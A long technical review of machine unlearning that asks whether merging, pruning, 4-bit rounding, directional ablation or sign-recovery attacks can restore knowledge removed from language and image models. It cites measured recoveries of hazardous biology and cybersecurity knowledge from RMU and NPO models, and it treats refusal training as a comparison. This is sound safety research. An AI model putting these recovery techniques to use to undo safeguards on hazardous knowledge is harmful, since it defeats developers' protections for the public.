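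Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found a similar jump in an image generator. As they moved from the original weights towards the unlearned ones, the images of many concepts looked the same over a wide range of mixtures, until each concept suddenly disappeared. A merge could therefore undo the forgetting of one concept but not another, depending on where each threshold lies. Lee and colleagues raise this as a practical problem for merging unlearned models while keeping everything forgotten.

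### Models that have each forgotten something different

Zhang and colleagues also merged CLIP models that had each forgotten a different class. Each model's partners could still recognise the class it had forgotten, so for that class they resembled sibling models that had never unlearned it.

| Model | Airplanes | Ships | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.5% | 68.1% | 68.6% |
| Forgot ships | 78.5% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
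| Forgot airplanes | 0.0% | 60.5% | 72.3% |
| Forgot cats | 72.7% | 51.5% | 0.0% |
| Merge of the first two | 10.0% | 10.0% | 58.4% |
| Merge of all three | 5.7% | 5.1% | 1.9% |

All three classes stayed forgotten in the final merge. The merged model still worked on the other seven classes, with an average accuracy of 66.4%, compared with 71.1% for the original.

The scores for airplanes and ships both fell when the cat model was added. Dilution alone can't explain this, because it should have weakened the other two updates and raised both scores. Zhang and colleagues don't give the merging weights, so the merge may not have been an equal average. Or the three updates may overlap, so that forgetting cats also helps the model forget airplanes.

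There is good evidence of such overlap in models that handle both text and images. In *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate LoRA adapter for each unlearning request, always starting from the same model. They then merged all but one of the adapters and tested the model on the omitted request. If each adapter affected only its own target, the model should have answered almost as well as the original, but it had partly forgotten the omitted target.

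A simple decomposition shows why overlap protects forgetting from dilution. If each update consists of a common part s and a specific part dᵢ, the average of k updates is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(s+d_i)=s+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}d_i.$$

The common part keeps its full size, while each specific part shrinks to 1/k of its size. If s already accounts for most of the blocking, adding more unlearned models does little to weaken that effect.

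Wang and colleagues built on this finding with a method that keeps the strongest directions of each adapter, limits the largest entries and adjusts the directions so that they cancel less, rather than simply averaging the adapters. After merging adapters for 100 requests, Qwen2-VL-7B correctly answered 28.7% of image questions about the latest targets, down from 89.1% for the original model. On retained material, it scored 75.6%, compared with 88.1% for the original. A pure 1/k dilution would have left almost nothing of any single adapter, so the shared directions or the scaling of the merge must have preserved the forgetting.

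The choice of unlearning method may determine how similar developers' weight updates are. Lee and colleagues studied a method that replaces an unwanted concept with a harmless one, called an anchor. Removing different concepts produced very similar weight changes when the anchor was the same. They also used TIES to merge up to twelve separately unlearned models, as a way to handle successive unlearning requests. This preserved the retained concepts better overall than the other general-purpose remedies they tried. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) describes a system that merges two complementary models to perform unlearning in a language model, which suggests that averaging does not routinely undo unlearning.

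### Shared and unshared knowledge

In all of these experiments, the researchers wanted the forgetting to survive merging. Work on ordinary merging suggests that forgetting in a single unlearned model is less likely to survive.

In *Forgetting of Task-Specific Knowledge in Model Merging-Based Continual Learning*, Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025) tested what happens to knowledge that only one model has. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of photos in 100 classes, and then fine-tuned copies of it with a small patch added to half of the pictures. The patch indicated the class by its colour in one version and by a pattern of black and white noise in the other. Each model learned its own clue, reaching over 98.5% accuracy when the patch was present.

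The ability to use either clue declined quickly along the path from one model's weights to the other's. The decline was especially abrupt for models trained separately rather than one after the other. But if both models had learned the same clue, the mixtures kept it. Accuracy on pictures without patches, an ability both models had from the start, also held steady or improved slightly.

Hess and colleagues say this agrees with experiments on language models by Zaman and colleagues (2024). The survey *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (2024) describes the same work, FuseToForget, as using merging to reduce bias and privacy problems in language models. The idea is that text memorised by only one model should fade when that model is merged with others that weren't trained on it.

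For unlearning, this means asking which models in the merge have the knowledge and which have the block.

| The other models in the merge | Knowledge | Block | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the material and never unlearned it | Shared | In one model | Knowledge returns |
| Unlearned the material in a similar way | Shared, if it remains in the weights | Shared | Material stays blocked |
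| Never learned the material | In one model | In one model | Both weaken, and recall probably stays poor |

The first row is the usual situation with WMDP, and the third fits TOFU.

The CLIP results contradict the first row, since airplanes stayed forgotten after a merge with models that recognised them, possibly because breaking an ability takes less precision than having one. A model that reads a coloured patch needs its new weights to work together and may fail when they are at half strength, while a large disturbance can still disrupt recognition at half its strength.

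RMU may be one of the robust methods, because it pushes activations towards a distant random point. Suppose that point is four times as far from zero as the original activation vector, and that activations change in proportion to the weights. In an equal merge of k models, the original vector keeps a fraction 1 − 1/k of its length, and the random part is 4/k times as long as the original vector was. With two models, the random part is still four times as long as the remaining original part. The two parts are equal at k = 5, and the original part is longer only in larger merges. A shorter target would make recovery easier because the two parts would be equal at a smaller k.

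The gradient-ascent and NPO models from the MUSE experiments look more fragile. Rounding to 4 bits undid much of their unlearning, so halving δ might too. But rounding also disturbs all the other weights, and a merge with similar models may disturb those less.

A direct test could use TOFU to separate these cases. One partner model would be trained on all the invented authors, and another only on the retained ones. If merging the unlearned model with the second partner brought back the forgotten answers, they could only have come from the unlearned model. Merging the retrained reference model with the first partner would show how much that partner contributes on its own.

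### Does merging bring back lost general knowledge?

Fine-tuning often makes a model lose some of its earlier abilities, and people use merging to restore them. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026), a doctoral thesis, describes mixing a fine-tuned model with its base as a common practice that researchers haven't studied very systematically. It has helped language models regain the ability to follow general instructions after they were fine-tuned to analyse animal sounds or control robots. *ORBIT* (2026) merges during fine-tuning and uses the distance between the models to decide when.

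He et al. ran a similar test on a larger scale. They took eight Llama and Gemma models with two to nine billion weights and fine-tuned separate copies of each for mathematics, coding, multilingual understanding, instruction following and safety. They then merged the five copies of each model and measured both the new skills and unrelated abilities such as general knowledge, reading comprehension and translation.

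Smaller merging coefficients preserved more of the base model's knowledge, as did keeping only a selected part of each change, as TIES does. Dropping changes at random, as in DARE, was less effective. He et al. think these methods work by keeping the merged model close to the base. The same reasoning applies to δ if the base is θ₀, the original model before unlearning. A merge that stays close to θ₀ should also recover some of what unlearning removed.

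But the new skills also survived. In the pretrained models with eight or nine billion weights, the merges consistently kept over 90% of the specialists' performance. In the smallest pretrained models, the best methods kept about 80%. The base models already had part of that performance, so the share of the newly learned skill that survived is lower than these percentages. Still, changes found in only one of five models can evidently survive merging, although the experiment with coloured patches might suggest otherwise.

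Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, are more sceptical about merging as a remedy. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before further training and incorrectly afterwards, correcting for lucky guesses. This catches losses that an average score can hide when gains on other questions offset them. Merging the base version of Qwen 2.5 with its 7-billion-weight Coder version did not reduce forgetting. They suspect that training on code had moved the weights too far.

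If they are right, the distance between the models limits what merging can restore. An unlearned model usually stays much closer to its original than Coder does to the Qwen base, so this is weak evidence that merging would fail against unlearning. It matters more when choosing which model to merge with, since a distant sibling model could spoil the merge even if it has the missing knowledge. Some of Coder's losses may also not reflect lost knowledge. Harmon and colleagues found that it sometimes added unwanted code after an answer, which made the answer hard to extract.

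### Refusal training as a comparison

Safety training is another change that developers make to limit what a model will do, and users may remove it by merging. In MergeBench, the safety specialist model was trained to refuse harmful requests, and He and colleagues tested the merged models on four sets of prompts, which covered harmful requests, attempts to get around refusals, and harmless questions that sound dangerous.

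The 80% and 90% figures are averages over all five skills, so they don't measure how well refusals survived. A merge could do well on mathematics and coding and still lose much of its safety training. The base model also matters, because an instruction-tuned one may already refuse some requests. All five specialists would then share that behaviour, and merging should preserve it. With a pretrained base, refusals come mainly from one specialist. Comparing safety scores between merges from the two kinds of base would test the prediction about shared and unshared changes, using a behaviour that is closer to unlearning than image recognition is.

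Even then, the comparison would be imperfect. Refusal training teaches a model a recognisable response, which the other specialists' training may reinforce or counteract. Unlearning often leaves no such response to preserve, and to undo it a merge only has to restore enough of the old behaviour for the correct answer to outscore the alternatives.

### How often people merge open models

Crisostomi puts merged models at roughly 30% of those on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Their share of the models people use every day may be lower, because merging can produce a competitive leaderboard entry with little compute, sometimes without a graphics card. The figure does show that many people have the tools to merge models and regularly do so.

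Some developers also merge models before release. He and colleagues report that Meta averaged versions of Llama 3 trained with different settings, and that Cohere combined separately trained specialist models to make Command A, but they describe such cases as exceptions among large developers. They also warn that models derived from the same base model don't always merge well. For example, combining CodeLlama with Llama-2-Chat significantly degraded performance, although both come from Llama 2.

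For unlearned models, the order of release matters here too. If every public fine-tune comes from the unlearned version, averaging them leaves δ at full strength. If the original was released first, its fine-tunes remain available, and anyone who merges them with the unlearned version dilutes δ, even unintentionally.

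## Measurements of the unlearning update

Pruning and rounding almost completely undo unlearning in some models and barely affect it in others. This difference probably comes from the update δ, which researchers can examine directly when they have the weights from before and after unlearning.

Three properties should make the unlearning update δ easy to isolate. If it is confined to a few layers, the holder has fewer layers to search. If it acts along a few directions, the holder has only a few vectors to estimate. If it overlaps little with what other tasks use, removing it does little damage to them. An update can have one of these properties without the others. For example, LoRA adapters in every layer change many layers but only a few directions in each matrix.

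### Counting directions

The singular value decomposition, or SVD, shows how many directions a change uses. If ΔW is the part of δ that belongs to one weight matrix, the SVD writes it as

$$\Delta W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^\top,$$

where the uᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the vᵢ. Each term measures how much of the layer's input lies along vᵢ, multiplies that by the singular value σᵢ, and adds the result to the output along uᵢ. The rank of ΔW is the number of singular values above zero.

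Suppose unlearning changes a matrix of four weights by these amounts, in thousandths:

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}=9\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+1\cdot\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The change has singular values 9 and 1, so its rank is 2. The larger term accounts for 81/82, or about 99%, of the squared size of the change, so the change is close to rank one. Removing that term leaves entries of ±0.5.

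Low rank is different from sparsity, which means that most entries are zero. The matrix above, for example, has no zeros. A change with 5 in the top left and bottom right corners and zeros elsewhere has zeros in half its entries, but its singular values are 5 and 5, so removing one direction leaves half of the squared size. A holder can exploit sparsity by pruning and low rank by removing directions.

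There is some theoretical reason to expect the unlearning update to span few directions. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) analyses gradient ascent in linear regression, where the weights move only within the span of the forget-set inputs, so with two forget examples they stay in a plane however long the run lasts. In a language model, each token contributes a rank-one term to a weight matrix's gradient, the outer product of the layer's input and the error signal at its output. The unlearning method *RepSelect* (2026) uses this structure to choose which directions to leave alone.

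The rank of the gradient therefore can't exceed the number of tokens, but this limit only matters when there are fewer tokens than matrix rows. Forty TOFU question-answer pairs of 50 tokens each make 2,000 tokens, fewer than the 4,096 rows of a typical matrix, but 400 pairs make 20,000. The retain set adds further terms, and common optimizers rescale each weight's gradient separately, which can raise the rank. Whether δ is close to low rank depends on how similar the tokens' contributions are, so it has to be measured.

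### Directional ablation as a weight edit

Directional ablation removes the part of an activation vector y that lies along a unit vector r, leaving y − r(rᵀy). If r = (0.6, 0.8) and y = (2, 1), the part along r has length 2.0, and removing it leaves (0.8, −0.6). When y is the output of a matrix W, replacing W with W′ = (I − rrᵀ)W removes that part for every input. This adds −r(rᵀW) to W, which is a rank-one change.

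Applying this to a whole transformer takes more work because each layer adds its output to a running sum of earlier layers' outputs. To keep one direction out of the sum everywhere, someone who holds the weights has to edit every matrix that adds to the sum. Łucki and colleagues removed a different direction at each layer while the model ran. Editing the matrices can't reproduce that exactly, because the part of the sum along one layer's direction may come from earlier layers.

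Łucki and colleagues got these results for RMU, NPO and DPO using directions taken from the difference between the original and unlearned models. DPO is the refusal training they used for comparison. The recovered shares are calculated from their scores.

| Questions | Training | Before and after ablation | Recovered share | MMLU before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | RMU | 29.9%, 64.7% | 101% | 57.1%, 57.3% |
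| Biology | NPO | 29.5%, 45.1% | 45% | 52.1%, 45.6% |
| Biology | DPO | 27.9%, 50.7% | 62% | 49.7%, 46.7% |
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 27.7%, 41.6% | 93% | 57.1%, 57.3% |
| Cybersecurity | NPO | 32.7%, 23.4% | none | 55.2%, 25.6% |
| Cybersecurity | DPO | 33.5%, 36.9% | 37% | 55.0%, 53.2% |

The ablated RMU model's biology score is slightly above the original model's 64.4%, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The DPO biology score is less certain, because the paper's appendix gives 56.1% for what appears to be the same test.

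Removing RMU's directions did not lower MMLU accuracy, so other tasks hardly seem to depend on them. Removing NPO's directions lowered MMLU accuracy by 6.5 points in the biology model and to chance level in the cybersecurity model. In the cybersecurity model, removing a single direction at layer 15 gave 35.0% on cybersecurity and left MMLU at 55.4%, so most of the MMLU loss came from ablating every layer.

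RMU's directions are also confined to a few layers. Ablating only layers 5, 6 and 7, which RMU had changed, recovered everything, and ablating layer 7 alone brought the biology score to 56.7%. For NPO and DPO, Łucki and colleagues ablated five layers one at a time, and the score never exceeded about 38%. The NPO and DPO models seem to spread the block over many layers, or at least to repeat it in them.

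Someone without the original model can estimate the unlearning direction by comparing the unlearned model's activations on hazardous questions and harmless text. For RMU, using this estimate raised biology accuracy to 52.5% with Wikipedia as the harmless text and 54.6% with MMLU questions, recovering about 66% and 72% of the accuracy that unlearning had removed. MMLU accuracy fell to 52.4% and 53.7%, respectively. Hazardous questions differ from harmless text in subject as well as in the noise that RMU adds, so the estimated direction probably contains some ordinary biology, which would explain the loss.

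Access to the original model mattered less for NPO. The Wikipedia comparison raised the NPO model's biology score to 49.4%, slightly above the 45.7% reached in the same set of tests using the original. So having the original doesn't guarantee a better direction when one direction per layer describes the change poorly.

### LUNAR and a change to one matrix

LUNAR (LLM unlearning via neural activation redirection) changes even less of the model than RMU. It retrains a single matrix in one layer so that questions about the forget set produce activations like those that normally lead the model to say it doesn't know.

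An unreviewed project posted on a forum in 2026 examined how unlearning changed a weight matrix in Llama-2-7B. After unlearning facts from synthetic legal contracts, the model answered about 5% of questions about them correctly. An SVD of the difference between the original and updated matrices showed that the change was close to rank one. Removing the main direction of this change from the matrix's output restored accuracy to 100%.

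The project also estimated the direction without the original weights or any information about which layer LUNAR had edited. At each of the 32 layers, it compared the model's average activations on refused questions with those on answered questions. The difference was by far the largest at layer 22, which LUNAR had edited. Removing the estimated direction at half strength restored 45% of the answers.

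The estimate had a cosine similarity of 0.988 with the true direction, so its best-fitting multiple would differ from the true vector by only about 15% of that vector's length. An error that small seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between 45% and 100%. The strength of the intervention also mattered, since stronger removal produced garbled text and weaker removal produced fluent but wrong answers.

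These measurements come from one project on one model, which had learned made-up contracts in a short round of fine-tuning. The project tested LUNAR on only one layer. The results might differ for a version that edits several layers, or for a model that learned the facts over months of training.

### Which weights the methods change

*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) reports that gradient ascent and NPO, in their usual form, train every weight in Llama-2-7B, and that LUNAR trains 1.75 million. The LUNAR figure looks too low for a whole matrix of the kind it edits, which has about 45 million weights in this model. Even 45 million is less than 1% of the model's weights.

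A developer can use almost any unlearning loss to train only part of a model, as Dang and colleagues did with three layers. *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (2025) applied gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO to only a tenth of the weights in BERT-family models, which are small language models used mostly to classify text. With NPO, training that tenth at more than three times the learning rate gave scores within two percentage points of those from training all the weights. A narrower update may therefore need to change each weight more to have the same effect.

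These counts show which weights can change, but not how the change is distributed among them. A calculation in *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) suggests that gradient ascent makes small changes to many weights. Under a limit on retain-set damage in Llama-3.1-8B, the change to each weight would be large enough to guarantee that it survives 4-bit rounding only if the method trained fewer than 0.001% of the weights. This theoretical bound depends on that limit, so it can't replace a measurement of how much each weight moved.

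When unlearning uses LoRA, the adapter's rank limits the number of directions in which the update can change each weight matrix. If the developer publishes the adapter as a separate file, the holder can leave it out and use the original model. Once the developer merges the adapter into the weights, its low rank is no longer visible, because W + ΔW generally has full rank even when ΔW does not. The holder then needs the original matrix or those of several sibling models to find the change.

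Other methods set the rank during training. *SEMU* (2025) keeps only the largest singular directions of the forget-set gradient. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) also discards the weak directions, on the grounds that they are less reliable for forgetting and may interfere with retained knowledge. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) instead gives every singular direction the same size at each step, which should produce an update of much higher rank. All three can start from the same kind of loss, so the loss alone doesn't determine the update's rank.

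### Directions in the activations

A literature search found no published singular values of the weight changes from gradient ascent, NPO or RMU. The closest evidence is about activations, which are easier to compare between models but don't reveal the rank of δ.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, measured how far unlearning moved Llama-3.1-8B's activations on forget-set text along each principal component. The principal components are the perpendicular directions along which the original model's activations vary most. A component's change ratio is its share of the total movement, so if the movements along three components are 8, 1 and 1, the leading component has a change ratio of 80%. After gradient ascent, most of the change lay along the leading components, and other unlearning losses gave the same pattern.

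Further training on related examples often reversed over 90% of the change along these components, and much less along the minor ones. Xiao and colleagues explain this with a linear approximation, in which the reversed share after T training steps is roughly

$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where σₖ² is the variance along component k and c is a constant. By the time training has reversed 90% of the change along one component, it has reversed only about 2% along a component with a hundredth of the variance.

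This concentration may not be specific to unlearning, since halving all activations would also cause the largest changes along the components that vary most. Xiao and colleagues describe the leading components as directions that many texts share. A change along them uses few directions but overlaps a lot with other tasks, which could explain why ablating NPO's directions damaged general ability. Xiao and colleagues tested reversal only by further training, so the formula doesn't predict what pruning or ablation would recover.

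*Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer view of overlap because it tested unlearned models on questions unrelated to the forget set. The study collected activations while the original and unlearned models answered 3,000 MMLU questions, then used an SVD to find the main directions of variation. For NPO, the two models differed clearly along the first direction at the final layer. RMU caused no such shift at the final layer, but it did cause one in or near the layers it had edited. This shift was faint in Zephyr-7B, where it appeared only at layer 7, and strongest in Yi-34B, where it covered several layers.

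Chen and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell from a written answer whether the model had gone through unlearning. On MMLU questions, it was right 54% of the time for Zephyr with RMU, close to guessing, and 99% to 100% for Zephyr with NPO. They attribute the NPO result to worse answers even on unrelated questions, so an NPO model that kept more of its general ability might be harder to detect. RMU could also be detected on unrelated questions in some cases. The same kind of classifier was right 96% of the time for Yi-34B, and classifiers that used final-layer activations instead of text identified RMU almost perfectly in all four models.

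### How the methods compare

| Method | Layers changed | Directions | Overlap with other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent and gradient difference | All, unless the developer limits them | Activations change mainly along leading components; rank of δ not measured | Probably high, but no ablation test |
| NPO | All, unless the developer limits them | One per layer recovers 45% on biology; rank of δ not measured | High in the models tested |
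| RMU | Three in its standard form | One in each of three layers recovers everything on biology; rank of δ not measured | Low in Zephyr, higher in Yi-34B |
| LoRA unlearning | Wherever the adapters are | No more than the adapter's rank in each matrix | Not measured |
| LUNAR | One | Close to rank one in one model | Not measured |

The gap for RMU would be easy to fill because Zephyr-7B and its RMU version are both public. Anyone could subtract the weights and compute the singular values of the difference for three layers. RMU pushes all forget-set activations towards the same random vector, so one output direction probably dominates the change at layer 7. The changes at the two earlier layers are harder to predict, because the loss affects those layers only through layer 7.

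The comparison is too confounded to show that compactness causes recovery. RMU and LUNAR have the most compact updates and the most complete recoveries, but they also block knowledge differently from NPO. When Dang and colleagues confined NPO to three layers, pruning restored as much biology knowledge as it did from RMU, which suggests that location matters. Nobody seems to have varied the layers or the rank while keeping the loss, the model and the forget set fixed.

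### Detecting suppressed knowledge from activations

All of these measurements except the blind estimates need the original model. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich et al., 2026) proposes a test that needs only the unlearned one. The test takes a question about a named subject, replaces the name with something anonymous, and subtracts the activations for the anonymous version from those for the named version. Across many questions, these differences should point in similar directions if the model retains knowledge of the subject and scatter if it doesn't.

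In ten models from three families, this measure separated questions about Harry Potter from questions about TOFU's invented authors, whom none of the models had encountered. Peleg and colleagues then applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects: Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare. Gradient ascent reduced one Llama-3-8B model's score on forget-set questions to zero but barely changed the pattern of differences. RMU changed the pattern more but did not erase it. These results support the view that an unlearned model can give no correct answers and still represent the subject internally.

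The test is harder to use for predicting recovery, because more scatter can mean a higher or lower chance of recovery depending on the attack. When the prompt contained examples, models whose differences scattered more were less likely to recover (a correlation of −0.51). When the attack added a vector to the activations, they were more likely to recover (+0.48). With optimized inputs, models with more scatter on a similar measure of the unprocessed activations were also more likely to recover (+0.45).

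Gradient ascent was the only method that consistently reduced the attack with an added vector to near chance in all three models, even though it leaves the pattern largely intact, which should make the knowledge easy to recover. Peleg and colleagues didn't test pruning, rounding or merging, so it is unknown whether a more intact pattern makes knowledge easier or harder to recover with those operations.

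### A compact change can also delete

A compact update does not prove that the method only suppressed the knowledge, because a compact change can also delete knowledge that is stored compactly. Xu and colleagues offer some theoretical support for the suppression interpretation, arguing that small or localized changes can distort a model's answers while leaving its internal representations largely recoverable.

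Suppose one matrix holds all of a toy model's information about Orla Venn's birthplace. It outputs a score for Tarsk, a score for London and an amount of noise. One developer blocks the answer by adding noise whenever Venn's name appears, and another deletes the number that produces the Tarsk score. Each change affects a single entry of the matrix, so it has rank one.

| Model | Output for Venn (Tarsk, London, noise) | After removing the update's output direction |
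|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 0, 0) | |
| Blocked | (3, 0, 9) | (3, 0, 0) |
| Deleted | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The SVD finds one direction in each case, but ablating it restores the answer only in the blocked model. A compact change can also delete information, as directional ablation itself does. Many different matrices W give the same product (I − rrᵀ)W, so the original cannot be recovered from the edited matrix alone.

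*ZeroUnlearn* (2026) uses closely related algebra to remove facts. It multiplies one layer's weight matrix on the left by a new matrix constrained by a projector of the form I − VVᵀ. The compactness of this edit shouldn't count against the method without evidence that the facts return. But the edit doesn't prove deletion either, because a model may store the same fact in several layers, and removing one copy can leave the others usable.

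The recovery test must not put the knowledge back. Subtracting the full δ would restore Tarsk even in the toy model where it was deleted, because δ contains the missing number. Removing a direction is a fairer test, even if the tester used the original model to find it, because removal adds nothing to the activations. The same few directions also have to work for hundreds of questions with different answers, so they are unlikely to contain the answers. The ablation results for RMU and LUNAR are therefore strong evidence of suppression. The small number of layers these methods edit would not be enough evidence on its own.

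## Cases where the removal was itself pruning or weight arithmetic

Developers can also use pruning or weight arithmetic to do the unlearning itself. Setting a weight to zero destroys its old value, though the zero is often easy to spot. Subtracting a vector usually leaves no such sign, but anyone who can work out the vector can add it back.

### Deleting neurons from a language model

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, remove abilities by deleting neurons, mainly in the feed-forward blocks, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. They give each neuron n the score

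$$\text{Score}(n)=\frac{I_{\text{forget}}(n)}{I_{\text{retain}}(n)+\epsilon},$$

where I is the neuron's average absolute activation on a dataset and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on computer code and 0.1 on general text scores about 6. One that averages 0.9 on both scores about 1, so it survives longer even though it is more active on code. They delete the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, recompute the scores and repeat, because backup parts of a network sometimes step in after a deletion.

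In the 6.7-billion-weight version of OPT, an open language model from Meta, reducing next-token accuracy on code by about 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by 20%. Reducing code accuracy by 35% reduced general-text accuracy by only 5%. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages was harder, presumably because the languages have much in common.

The type of neuron pruned matters in some models. In the 1.3-billion-weight OPT, pruning feed-forward neurons reduced performance on code by up to 59.6 points more than on general text, compared with up to 28.4 points for neurons in the attention blocks. In Pythia, a model of similar size, the largest difference was about 46 points for either type. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, makes neurons more specialised. Pythia was trained without dropout.

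They also pruned GPT-2 Large to make it less toxic. Deleting 6.5% of the attention neurons lowered the share of toxic outputs from 3.5% to 0.3% and raised perplexity on general text by 0.5. Ilharco and colleagues' task negation achieved a similar reduction with the same increase in perplexity, but it started from a higher rate of toxic outputs, so the two methods are hard to rank.

Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that methods like theirs are more likely than other ways of controlling a model to remove an unwanted behaviour rather than hide it. They did not retrain the pruned models to test this, because they considered retraining too expensive.

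A good argument for edits without training is that deleting a neuron means setting all its incoming and outgoing weights to zero, and they stay at zero after rounding, scaling or further pruning. If the model still has the ability, it must be somewhere else in the network.

Merging can restore a pruned neuron, but only with another model's weights. If a holder averages the pruned model with an intact sibling, the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights each return at about half strength, so its contribution to the output returns at about a quarter. In an equal merge with four intact siblings, the contribution returns at 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Because the siblings supply all of this, a recovery would reveal nothing about what the pruned model had kept.

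### What the zeros give away in an image generator

Zeros also show which weights the developer removed. In *Roots Beneath the Cut*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that this information can be enough to undo part of the removal. They attacked the image generator Stable Diffusion after it was pruned with ConceptPrune, an existing method that zeroes individual weights linked to a concept. Their attack uses no images, no training and none of the weights' original values.

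It relies on the fact that the weights in a trained matrix are not independent of each other. In the toy matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&-2&6\\2&-1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

the second row is half of the first. If a developer deletes the 3, the other five numbers still show what it was, provided the holder knows which entry is missing. Without that knowledge, a zero could be just another weight.

Real weight matrices follow such patterns only loosely, and Zhang and colleagues could not recover the exact values. They recovered over 70% of the signs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The signs mattered more than the sizes. When they restored the true signs but used random sizes, much of the erased concept came back. When they restored the true sizes but used random signs, the model did even worse than after pruning.

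The main test covered twelve kinds of object, such as churches, parachutes and school buses. For each, the researchers generated 500 images and had an image classifier judge them. Average accuracy was 93% for the original model, 8% after pruning and 54% after the attack, so the attack recovered about 54% of the lost accuracy. The results ranged from 26% for French horns to 80% for starfish. Pruning had also lowered accuracy on other objects from 93% to 80%, and the attack reversed most of this side effect, raising accuracy to 91%.

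Four-bit rounding averaged only 12%, as expected if rounding leaves zeros at zero. French horns account for nearly all of that gain, and the paper does not explain why rounding worked for them.

The attack was much less effective at restoring explicit images. On three sets of prompts, the best settings recovered 12%, 16% and 39% of the nudity detections that pruning had removed. Accuracy for churches ranged from 11% to 62% depending on one setting. The twelve-object average uses the same value of that setting for every object, so it doesn't depend on tuning the attack for each one.

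Zhang and colleagues claim that once an attacker knows where the critical weights are, their attack works no matter how the unlearning method changed them. They tested this on two methods that retrain the critical weights instead of zeroing them, and the attack raised accuracy from 21% to 66% and 68%. But they located the weights using the methods' own selection rules. An attacker with only the published model would need another way to find the weights, because there would be no zeros to look for.

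### Hiding the cut

As a defence, Zhang and colleagues fill the zeros with random noise that resembles ordinary weights. How well this hides them depends on the size of the noise. Suppose a developer replaces a share α of all weights, and an attacker looks at the weights within some small distance of zero. The share of those that the developer replaced is

$$p=\frac{\alpha P_M}{\alpha P_M+(1-\alpha)P_U},$$

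where P_M and P_U are the chances that a replaced weight and an untouched weight fall within that distance. In the next example, the developer replaces 1% of the weights, the untouched weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, and the attacker's range is one standard deviation of the noise on either side of zero.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Replaced weights among those in range |
|---|---|
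| 0.02 | 1% |
| 0.002 | 8% |
| 0.0001 | 63% |

When the noise is as large as the ordinary weights, searching near zero for replaced weights is no better than picking weights at random, but when the noise is tiny, most of the weights in that range are replaced ones.

The noise hardly affected the unlearning except at its largest size, where it damaged the model. Zhang and colleagues then attacked the protected models at two noise levels. Accuracy on the erased objects was 6% at the lower level and 11% at the higher.

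The first of these results is less reassuring than it looks. The researchers' formula implies that very small noise should leave the pruned weights easy to find, so the attack probably failed because it looked for exact zeros. An attacker who expected the defence could search for unusually small weights instead. The noise also doesn't change the surviving weights, so it doesn't remove any information they hold about the deleted ones.

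### Would the leak occur in language models?

Language models also consist largely of weight matrices, so a method that zeroes scattered weights in them could leak in the same way. Whether it does depends on how well the surviving weights predict the signs of the zeroed ones, which may differ between an image generator and a language model.

Deleting whole neurons should be safer. If a developer deletes the entire second row of the toy matrix, nothing remains to compare with the first row. The deleted row could have been half the first, minus three times the first, or unrelated to it. The selective pruning of Pochinkov and Schoots removes complete rows and columns in this way. The developer can also cut the zeroed rows and columns out and publish a slightly smaller matrix, which gives the same outputs and has no zeros to find.

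The kind of knowledge may matter too. An image generator only has to draw something that a classifier recognises as a church, but naming the birthplace of one author out of thousands may need more accurate weights than a rough restoration provides. A general ability such as programming might not need such accurate weights.

None of this protects a pruned model whose original is public, because the holder can copy the missing weights from the original or just use the original.

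### Subtracting what several fine-tunes agree on

Task negation replaces the original weights θ₀ with θ₀ − λτ, where τ comes from fine-tuning a copy on the forget set. The result depends heavily on the fine-tuning settings. Kim, Han and Choe (2025) found in *NegMerge* that accuracy on the forget set could vary by up to 15 percentage points between settings.

Developers normally try many settings and keep the best vector. NegMerge uses all of them, typically 10 to 30. It keeps only the weights for which every vector has the same sign, averages those entries and subtracts the result. Here is an example with three vectors, in thousandths:

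| Weight | Vector 1 | Vector 2 | Vector 3 | Plain average | NegMerge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6 | +3 | +3 | +4 | +4 |
| B | +5 | −4 | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| C | −2 | −1 | −3 | −2 | −2 |

The idea is that the forget set pushes a weight the same way in every run, while differences in sign between runs come from the settings. An experiment with CLIP, which originally recognised 59.6% of car models, supports this. Subtracting the average of all entries lowered that figure to 31.7%, subtracting only the entries with consistent signs lowered it to 27.4%, and subtracting only the conflicting ones lowered it to 40.2%. ImageNet accuracy was about 60% in all three cases.

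NegMerge reduced the smallest CLIP model's average accuracy over eight image tasks from 48.1% to 20.8%, compared with 23.6% for the best single vector. It changed only 5% to 10% of the weights, but the untouched weights aren't zero, so someone with the model can't tell which ones changed without something to compare them with.

### What it takes to reverse a negation

Adding λτ back restores the original weights exactly, but someone without those weights has to estimate τ again, normally by fine-tuning on the forget set or similar data.

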